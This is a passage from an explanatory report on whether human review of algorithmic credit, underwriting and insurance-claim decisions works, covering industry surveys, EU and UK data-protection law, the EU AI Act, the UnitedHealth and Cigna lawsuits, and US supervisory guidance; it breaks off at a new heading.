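Of the 94 life insurers that were using, planning or exploring AI, 55 said they did not track which policies they had issued using AI and which had gone through full underwriting. The NAIC seems to have read the question as being about using AI to do the tracking, and thinks these firms very likely track policies in other ways. A firm that kept no record of which policies were which could not later compare deaths in the two groups.

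The life survey also found that 46 of 95 insurers had adopted practices on accountability for the unintended effects of algorithms in pricing and underwriting. This doesn't necessarily show widespread neglect, because only about 50 firms had answered the questions about using AI for those tasks. The 46 could include nearly all of those firms or not much more than half.

In Britain, 88% of firms that used AI monitored accuracy or similar measures. For a lender, these measures may cover only the applicants it accepted.

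### How well firms understand their models

In the British survey, 34% of firms that used AI or planned to within three years said they completely understood the AI technologies in their operations, whether built or bought, and 46% said they understood them only partially. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses. American life insurers relied on suppliers even more for automated approval or denial, where third parties had developed 28 of the 52 models whose origin the insurers reported.

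Each firm gave one answer about how well it understood all of its AI, so a bank that knows its credit model thoroughly but not a chatbot it bought might answer "partial". A firm that answers "complete" may have a lower standard for understanding. Of the firms using AI, 81% apply some method of explaining its output, and 64% use Shapley values, the idea behind the SHAP software. But work by Blattner and colleagues suggests that an explanation listing the most influential facts can miss the one causing the problem.

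It is also unclear who in a firm needs to understand the model. In Britain, 72% of firms made executives accountable for AI and its outputs, 64% made developers accountable and 57% made the staff who used it accountable. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. A developer may understand the model completely while the underwriter who reviews its recommendations does not.

### What a report of human review leaves out

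*Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop" as a core principle among European insurers. Firms have a reason to emphasise it, because EIOPA's chair has said that the authority wants to see strong human oversight. Some insurers also interpret it loosely. One American life insurer wrote that "human intelligence is 100%" and then that 22% of its cases were processed without a person. The NAIC noted that many companies gave the same stock answer to several questions.

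Even an honest and precise survey answer reveals little about whether human review works. Suppose three insurers each have an algorithm that recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and each has an employee review every refusal.

| Insurer | Refusals reversed | Reversed rightly | Reversed wrongly | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
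| C | 100 | 20 | 80 | 110 |

All three could truthfully report that a person makes the final decision on every refusal, even though review reduces errors at A, changes nothing at B and more than doubles them at C. Similarly, when the Chinese lender reintroduced loan officers, its answer on a survey form would have changed from "automated" to "human decision", but the form would not have shown that the officers appeared to reduce profit on 43% of loans.

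Complaints could provide some outside evidence, but many firms don't count them. Of the 94 life insurers, 74 let applicants contest an adverse decision, and only 38 logged how many did.

A regulator could improve the questionnaire by asking how many recommendations reviewers had changed in the past year. The answers would distinguish insurer B from A and C. To tell A from C, someone independent would have to decide a sample of the cases again, including refusals that the insurers' reviewers had not changed.

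## Laws and court cases on human review

Law is one reason so many firms report that a person reviews their decisions. Some rules apply only when an algorithm decides alone, so a firm can avoid them by adding a reviewer. Other rules require a reviewer. So far, lawmakers have mostly accepted a reviewer's presence as enough. They could instead ask for evidence that the review works, such as how many errors the reviewer caught and how many correct decisions she reversed.

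### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so a firm can break the rule even if no applicant has objected.

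A firm may fully automate a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a life insurer will usually need explicit consent to automate decisions based on medical records.

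Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month. It could let its algorithm decide, rely on the contract exception, and have an employee review the 50 refusals that applicants challenge. Or it could have an employee sign all 1,000 refusals and argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made every decision. Applicants might then be worse off, because they would lose the right to contest a decision that the algorithm made in practice.

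European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that tried to close this gap. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard requires more than a person's presence, but it does not test the results of her review. A reviewer with full authority may still approve everything, either because she has stopped reading or because she agrees with the algorithm each time.

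### When a credit score is already a decision

The CJEU's best-known ruling on Article 22 is about SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies banks and other firms with scores predicting how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only its clients made decisions about her.

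In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU had to decide whether a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment, which the credit agency SCHUFA produced automatically. The effect was significant because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore an automated decision when the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

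The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had scored her. The bank might have to, but it could not, because SCHUFA had not told the bank how the score worked.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German website on constitutional law, notes that a score did not obviously count as a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave. The ruling also sets no threshold for "strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that adding people to the process did not help the banks if those people followed the score almost every time. This is the commentators' interpretation, since the judges did not examine what bank employees did.

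If their reading is right, the test measures how much a score influences the decision, not how carefully anyone checked the score. Suppose two banks each get 100 applicants with low scores, and the loan officers at each bank refuse 97. At one bank the officers never open the files, while at the other they read every file and find three applicants whose scores rest on a mistake. A court that counted only refusals would treat the two banks alike.

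The test also gets harder to pass as the algorithm improves, because a careful officer should agree with a more accurate score more often. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 might tell its officers to disagree with the score more often. This could easily do harm, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment reversed about twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones.

The ruling's effect on a bank that calculates its own scores is less clear. Such a bank already has the information an applicant would need, so the concern about a gap in protection is weaker. Applicants could still argue that an employee who nearly always follows the bank's score adds nothing to the decision.

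Credit scoring continued in Germany after the ruling. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national statute provided a valid exception. That court doubted it did, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation. A national law that authorises automated scoring must also include safeguards, including suitable statistical methods, steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and the right to human intervention. The duty to minimise errors is the closest Article 22 comes to requiring evidence of results, but it applies to the algorithm and not to the person who reviews it.

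### What an applicant can learn about her score

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. In 2025, the CJEU ruled on how much a scoring company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low in an automated assessment. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

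The CJEU ruled that the company has to explain to CK, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Sending her a complicated formula or describing every step would not meet that duty, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had instead thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

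For the loan applicant in the earlier examples, such an explanation might be that her score was 590, the bank's cut-off was 600, and she would have scored 640 without last year's missed payment. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, she knows what to dispute. But the explanation would not help her discover that the algorithm overstates the risk of everyone in her town. Finding that fault requires examining thousands of files, as outside audits do.

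Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. A judge may therefore be able to check the company's account even if the applicant cannot.

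Review at an applicant's request has an advantage over review of every case, because applicants who object may have information the algorithm lacked. The hypothetical reviewer corrects 40% of an algorithm's errors and reverses 4% of its correct decisions. If 20 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and she reviews them all, she corrects 8 errors and reverses about 39 correct refusals. If 100 of those applicants complain, 15 of them rightly, and she reviews only these 100, she corrects 6 errors and makes between 3 and 4 new ones, so the total falls. She would probably do better if the complaints came with documents. But the five wrongly refused applicants who never complained get no review, and they may be the people least able to write a good letter.

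### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. A bank or insurer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

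In finance, the high-risk list covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover the pricing of car or home insurance, or private insurers' decisions on claims, although claims are where the gap is widest between what the algorithm is designed to achieve and what the customer is entitled to.

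Article 14 does not require a person to decide each application. A bank could fully automate loan approvals while its staff monitored the results and kept the power to intervene, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Article 14's warning about over-reliance is sensible, but being aware of the problem does little to prevent it. In the experiments with radiologists and recruiters, training and accuracy figures did not lead people to use advice well. Article 14 also does not warn about algorithm aversion, which did at least as much damage in some of those experiments. A compliance officer who took the text literally might train reviewers to be more suspicious of an algorithm they already trusted too little.

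Whether the Act requires evidence depends on what "effectively" means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight can do this in three ways, because a person can take over when the system reaches its limits, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. On this view, a lender that claims its reviewers catch errors would have to show that they do, while one that only wants someone to take over in a crisis would have to show that the person notices the crisis in time.

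Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system, in which someone might check for declining accuracy or unfair differences between groups and then have the model retrained. Their framework, which came out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, is a proposal for organising oversight and not a test of whether it works. Courts do not have to read Article 14 this way. A bank could read the article as a list of required features and training courses, and under that reading it could comply without ever counting a reviewer's mistakes.

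The EU AI Act's human oversight duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in these decisions.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new rules that took effect in February 2026. British lenders no longer have to justify fully automated decisions under one of the three exceptions and can usually rely on the ordinary grounds for using personal data, such as legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so the change helps card issuers more than life insurers.

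Applicants keep most of their rights after the decision. The lender must tell them about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Daily practice may therefore change little for a bank that already relied on the contract exception. The larger difference is that, by default, the British rule permits automated decisions and the European rule prohibits them.

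Parliament also defined a solely automated decision more explicitly, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". A firm judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail by regulation. "Meaningful" should rule out an employee who approves cases without examining them, but the Act does not require firms to show that their reviewers improve decisions. A bank could describe a reviewer's training, powers and time per case without ever checking whether her involvement helps or harms applicants.

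### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the United States, the main disputes are about health insurance claims. UnitedHealth, one of the country's largest health insurers, sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own insurance. Some patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need this care.

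Former patients and the families of patients who have died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing, gives both sides' positions, and they agreed on no facts. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones who had similar basic characteristics, and that its estimate was the main factor in how much care the insurer paid for. They also allege that the company forced nurses and doctors to follow the estimate exactly. UnitedHealth replies that physicians, not AI, made the decisions the plaintiffs complain about. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, said the tool is not for making coverage decisions.

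According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news organisation STAT reported from internal documents that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. A nurse had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm if managers applied the goal to each patient, but she could have disagreed often if they applied it to the average across many patients, as long as her longer and shorter stays balanced out. No court has made a finding on this.

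The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed and what documents the company must produce. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and kept two that rest on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company did what they said. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether nH Predict decides coverage, since the parties can argue that later.

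The same order cites a 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the rate would also have risen if the company had previously paid for care its plans did not cover. Someone would have to re-examine individual denials to know how many were wrong.

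The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that would be unusually informative about human review. They include material on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool. The company does not have to hand over the source code, but the pay and discipline records are probably more useful for judging whether reviewers could disagree with the algorithm.

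The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The order gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of customers. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

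That argument arose from how the plaintiffs want to measure their losses. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure is the extra premium customers paid for a review process they did not get. On this theory, human review is part of what the insurer sold. Customers could have a claim even if nH Predict was more accurate than a doctor, just as someone who paid for a handmade table could complain about receiving a better one from a factory. The insurer would have kept this particular promise if a doctor had read the file and wrongly denied care. The surviving claims are therefore mainly about who made the decisions, and resolving them will not show how accurate those decisions were.

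### Cigna and PxDx

The dispute over Cigna, another large insurer, concerns doctors who did sign the denials. Its PxDx system compares the codes for a patient's test or procedure and diagnosis, and flags claims where the two do not match its list. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

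Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests. It also says that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment. Patients may still be billed for that treatment if the claim is denied.

In July 2023, customers sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it had let the system replace the individual review they were owed. The court dismissed part of the case in March 2025 and allowed the rest to continue. This means only that some of the claims would be legally valid if the customers' allegations were true. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case in January among those still to come before the courts.

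Speed alone does not prove that the denials were wrong. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the file will reach the same decision as one who denies the claim immediately. But the diagnosis code may be incomplete, or the patient may have a second condition that justifies the test, and a doctor cannot notice either in about a second. Independent experts could re-examine a random sample of the 300,000 denials to estimate how often doctors missed such problems.

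### American rules on who may deny care

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage already require a physician or other suitable health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. Several states have set stricter rules for the plans they regulate, mostly by specifying who must make the decision.

| Rule | What people must do | Checks on results |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A physician or other qualified professional decides medical necessity, and software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground | The insurer periodically reviews the software's performance and outcomes, and the state can inspect it |
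| Texas, SB 815, in force since September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision on care, wholly or partly | The state can audit how the insurer uses the software |
| Arizona, HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | None |
| Connecticut's state health plans, September 2026 | A person reviews every adverse decision | Audits of the AI's accuracy |

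California's law also requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and forbids it to base its output only on data about groups of people. The rule addresses the kind of complaint the plaintiffs make about nH Predict, but it is harder to apply than it sounds, because any prediction about one patient comes from data about others.

The Texas wording is strict on its face, but software can influence a nurse's denials without making any itself if it approves most requests and sends her only the rest. The courts would have to decide whether such software "partly" makes those decisions, and their answer would determine how much of current practice is lawful.

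Connecticut's rules apply to the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which together have more than 270,000 members. WSHU's *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* reports that insurers running these plans also may not rely on AI alone to cut payments to doctors or to change a bill to a cheaper code. The insurers must disclose their governance and audit procedures to the state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, who oversees the plans.

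California and Connecticut therefore ask for some evidence of results as well as a human reviewer. But an accuracy audit is only as good as its standard for a correct decision, and there is no ready standard for insurance claims. An insurer could report that its software agrees with its own doctors 98% of the time, but this would not be evidence of accuracy if the doctors were following the software. Both states' rules also check the software rather than the reviewers, so an insurer could pass an accuracy audit of its AI even if its reviewers reversed good recommendations and missed bad ones.

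An insurer that automates decisions keeps its other duties, and wrongly denying a claim is still a breach of the policy. According to Mondaq, the NAIC holds that existing state insurance laws apply whether people, algorithms or outside suppliers make the decision.

### Green's criticism

The best-known criticism of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect, since they defer to bad advice, override good advice and introduce biases of their own. He also argues that a rule relying on such checking does harm because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and, when something goes wrong, lets the agency blame the employee who signed the decision instead of the officials who chose the system.

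Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the system goes live.

His first step has held up fairly well. The experiments on recruiters and radiologists fit it, although the random trial of discretion in trade credit showed that people with useful information of their own can improve on an algorithm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar complaint about American state laws, which he thinks may treat human presence as if it were human judgement. He reports that in his own research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later became worse at spotting even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether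 staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time. A bank could do this by planting errors.

The second step is harder to establish because it depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done. A human-review rule helped justify the use of a dangerous system if lawmakers would have banned it without the rule, but if they would have allowed it with no safeguard, an imperfect reviewer may be better than nothing. In consumer lending, the second possibility often seems more realistic because lenders widely used algorithmic credit scores long before anyone wrote rules about human review.

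Green's argument also needs some adjustment for private firms. A lender loses money when its algorithm approves bad loans, so it has a reason to find out whether human review works. It has much less reason to look for good applicants it refused, and an insurer may save money on claims it wrongly denied. His case for requiring evidence before adoption is strongest for these mistaken refusals and denials, where the firm's interests differ from the customer's.

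### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons, such as giving a justification, respecting the dignity of those affected, or making someone accountable. They want the law to state which role a person should play, since someone well placed for one may be useless for another.

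One such reason is contestability, meaning that the person affected can challenge the decision. The CJEU described the explanation owed to CK as a means for her to express her view and dispute the result. If an algorithm is right about 98% of the applicants it refuses, the other 2% still need someone who can look at their evidence and has the power to act on it. This is a much stronger argument for review on request than for having an employee sign every refusal before the applicant has said anything.

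Human review can also be defended as a way to respect people's dignity, which may be at stake even when a refusal is correct. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing care might reasonably want someone to listen to her and answer her questions, however accurate the program is. People will disagree about how much this is worth, and some applicants would prefer an instant decision to discussing their debts with a stranger. But a doctor who denies a claim in 1.2 seconds without speaking to the patient does nothing for her dignity, so many of the arrangements that firms call human review fail by this standard.

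The argument from responsibility is that somebody should answer for a decision that can cause a person to lose her home or medical care, but that does not have to be the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. If an employee has two minutes per file and a target that penalizes disagreement with the AI, holding her responsible protects her employer more than the applicant. Liability for the firm, or for a named executive who can change the targets, would fit the argument better.

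These replies weaken the case for judging review by accuracy alone, but firms still need evidence that their reviewers catch errors or give applicants a hearing. A bank that keeps reviewers so that applicants can contest decisions could record how many do so, how long they wait, whether the reviewer considers anything new, and how often the result changes. If the purpose is dignity, the bank could ask refused applicants whether anyone listened to them.

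The two aims can also conflict. A reviewer moved by an applicant's story may approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay, a decision that would seem humane at first but later harm the applicant. Insurance claims carry less of this risk because paying a doubtful claim does not put the patient in debt, although other customers bear the cost through their premiums. Lawmakers who want review to protect dignity or contestability can therefore accept a greater loss of accuracy in claims than in lending.

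## How supervisors examine models and their results

A firm can still use a bad model even if a person must review each refusal, so supervisors can also examine the model, the firm's control over it, and the decisions that result. They can do this without a reviewer who is more accurate than the algorithm, but they need good records of outcomes, which lenders and insurers often lack for the people they turned away.

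### Model validation in American banks

Model validation is an independent check, before and during use, that a model works as intended. For fifteen years, American banks followed validation guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal bank supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators examine whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense. They also compare its predictions with what later happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. The bank keeps monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change.

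Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 10%, the break-even point in the earlier example. Two years later, a validator looks at how 10,000 loans turned out.

| Credit score | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 6,000 | 120 | 126 |
| 650–699 | 3,000 | 150 | 159 |
| 600–649 | 1,000 | 80 | 140 |

The model did well for the two higher groups. In the lowest group, it predicted that 8% would default, but 14% did, so the bank lost $120,000 on loans that should have earned it $60,000. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could recalibrate the model, raise its cut-off or build a new model.

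But the error may come from an underwriter's choices rather than the model. If the bank sends applicants with scores of 600 to 649 to an underwriter, these 1,000 borrowers are the ones she approved. The model may have been right about the whole group, and she may have picked the worse risks from it. A validator who looked only at the model would then adjust a model that was already accurate. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some of the applicants she refused, chosen at random.

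SR 11-7 told banks to track how overrides performed, and treated overrides that consistently improved on a model's results as a sign that the model needed revision. The monitoring section of SR 26-2 does not mention overrides. Careful banks will still analyse them, but the loss of the passage is a step backwards because it was one of the few places where an American supervisor asked for evidence on whether human review worked.

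The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to all banking organisations, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All | Mainly those over $30 billion, plus smaller ones with unusually large model risk |
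| Models | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | "Complex" methods of this kind, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how much the bank relies on it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

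### Which AI the federal guidance covers

SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to most current credit models, including the boosted trees that many lenders use. It is less clear whether it covers very simple models. The regression formula that beat underwriters at the auto lender would count only if an examiner considered it complex, and the guidance does not define "complex".

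The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly, and told banks to work out suitable controls themselves. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on both. FinRegLab found that banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting, which limits the exclusion's effect on lending. The effect could grow if language models start to prepare the data.

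For example, a language model might read a shopkeeper's bank statements and pass her monthly income to an ordinary credit model. The guidance covers only the credit model. If the language model misreads one income in fifty, even a good credit model will give those applicants the wrong score. A thorough validator could still catch the problem, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk.

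The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", explicitly including its use in credit decisions. The framework covers testing, performance monitoring, and controls in which a person either approves an action or watches the system and can step in. Examiners may therefore review a national bank's system even if SR 26-2 leaves it out.

A larger limitation is that SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When a model wrongly refuses a borrower, the bank in the earlier example loses $300 of profit, but the borrower may lose the chance to buy a car she needs for work. A model's importance under the guidance also depends partly on the size of its portfolio, so a small loan programme may get little scrutiny even if its customers have nowhere else to borrow. Validation mainly protects the bank from its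 own mistakes, and applicants benefit when their interests coincide with the bank's.

### State examiners and smaller lenders

Most American banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, and many lenders are not banks. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published a framework that their state supervisors can use to examine how firms use AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), although the very largest banks have national charters.

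The CSBS framework for state examiners has a core guide with opening questions, a list of documents to request and steps for checking governance. A supplement for non-bank lenders covers outside suppliers, model risk and consumer protection. An optional worksheet helps examiners sort uses of AI by risk. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) contrasts an employee using generative AI to summarise documents with a system that materially influences credit decisions. An examiner with limited time should spend it on the credit system.

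According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a firm that says it uses no AI may still have to hand over its software and vendor inventories, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update. The insurers' surveys could also miss such AI, since a firm can answer honestly and still be wrong about what its software does.

CSBS calls the framework a discretionary tool. It creates no new legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to use. Some states have gone further. In a January 2026 bulletin, Michigan said it expects financial firms to have a written AI programme and that their decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". In September, Connecticut's banking department told the firms it regulates that it plans to review their AI systems and governance (Legal 500, *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions*, 2026).

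### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Roughly half the states have since issued it, according to Mondaq. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing the AI systems it uses, including those it buys. The bulletin also lists what a regulator may ask for in an examination, such as records of validation and testing.

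Insurers can match their controls to the harm a system could cause, and one factor they weigh is how far people take part in the final decision. An insurer that adds a reviewer who never changes a decision might therefore feel justified in testing the algorithm less, even though customers would face the same risk as under full automation.

The NAIC has been developing examination questions that could expose such an arrangement. Twelve states began piloting the questions, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, in March 2026. The supplement has four optional parts, covering where the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, its high-risk models, and the data those models use.

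Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the latest draft, under which examiners are to consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision and the experience to evaluate the tool. They are also to consider whether overrides happen and are recorded, and whether the insurer can show that review works, with measures such as override and escalation rates.

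These questions are much better than asking whether a person is involved. An insurer whose employee confirms every denial would have trouble answering them. An examiner would still need to have some cases decided again to learn whether the overrides were right.

Suppose a health insurer's algorithm recommends 1,000 denials and reviewers reverse 40. Independent experts examine 100 of the 960 denials that stood and find that 5 were wrong. The best estimate is that 48 customers were wrongly denied benefits, but because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 16 to 108. Even if the experts had found no mistakes in the sample, more than 30 of the 960 denials could still have been wrong. The experts would also have to examine the 40 reversals, because some of those may have been errors.

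The supplement does not require anything like this. It pairs questions with requests for documents, so that examiners need not take an insurer's word, and refers them to existing handbooks on how much to verify. The working group declined to adopt formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed. It added a question on whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and removed one about testing for proxies, variables that stand in for a characteristic such as race.

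### Leaving out simple models

Version 7.0 lets regulators leave out fixed formulas, rule-based systems, and some or all generalised linear models, a family of regressions that insurers have long used for pricing. The argument is that these models are static and transparent, and that insurers already submit them to regulators when they file their rates.

This would save everyone work and give examiners more time for models they know less about. It is probably sensible for pricing car insurance. But a rate filing shows how an insurer sets its prices, and may contain little about whom it refuses or how it decides claims. A fixed rule such as "deny this test unless the patient has one of these six diagnoses" is completely transparent, yet an insurer using it could still deny thousands of people the care their policies cover.

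Simple models also vary widely in how well they work, as the regressions at the auto lender and MassMutual did. A formula that never changes can become inaccurate as conditions change. One that an insurer fitted to repair costs in 2019 would have badly underestimated them a few years later.

The regulator decides whether to apply the exclusion, and the draft says that the type of model is only one factor in deciding whether to look more closely. A regulator could therefore exclude a pricing formula and still ask about a list of diagnosis codes that leads to denials.

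The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November 2026. It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted it. A Legal 500 article dated the day after the meeting ended still describes adoption as planned. If adopted, the supplement would be a tool for examiners and not a new insurance law, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026).

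### New York and Colorado

In a July 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing, New York's Department of Financial Services went further than the bulletin. It asks insurers to test whether algorithms or outside consumer data have unequal effects on protected groups.

Suppose a life insurer offers its best rate to 60% of applicants in group A and 45% of comparable applicants in group B. Group B's share divided by group A's is 0.75. This is the adverse impact ratio, one of several measures the letter suggests. The insurer then has to determine whether the gap has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, such as a real difference in expected deaths. If it does, the insurer still has to look for a less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. If dropping one purchased variable would raise group B's share to 54% and hardly change the accuracy of the model's predictions, the insurer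 should drop that variable.

The letter says insurers should repeat these tests regularly and after any important change to the model. It sets no passing ratio, so two insurers with the same gap could reach different conclusions. It also says insurers should give customers specific reasons for an adverse decision, and may not use a supplier's trade secrets as an excuse for being vague.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. The state's Division of Insurance has required life insurers to govern and document these systems since November 2023, and extended the requirement to car and health insurers in October 2025.

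The Division has had more difficulty setting numerical tests. Its 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums by race. If they found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, they would have had to search for the variables responsible. The Division had not finalized the draft by late 2025, so insurers still had no official numerical test, although the law and the governance rules applied without it.

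Under a fixed threshold, an insurer with a gap of 4.9 points could stop investigating, even if one easily replaceable variable caused the whole gap. But an outsider can check whether an insurer applied a numerical rule, which is much harder with a general duty to be fair.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

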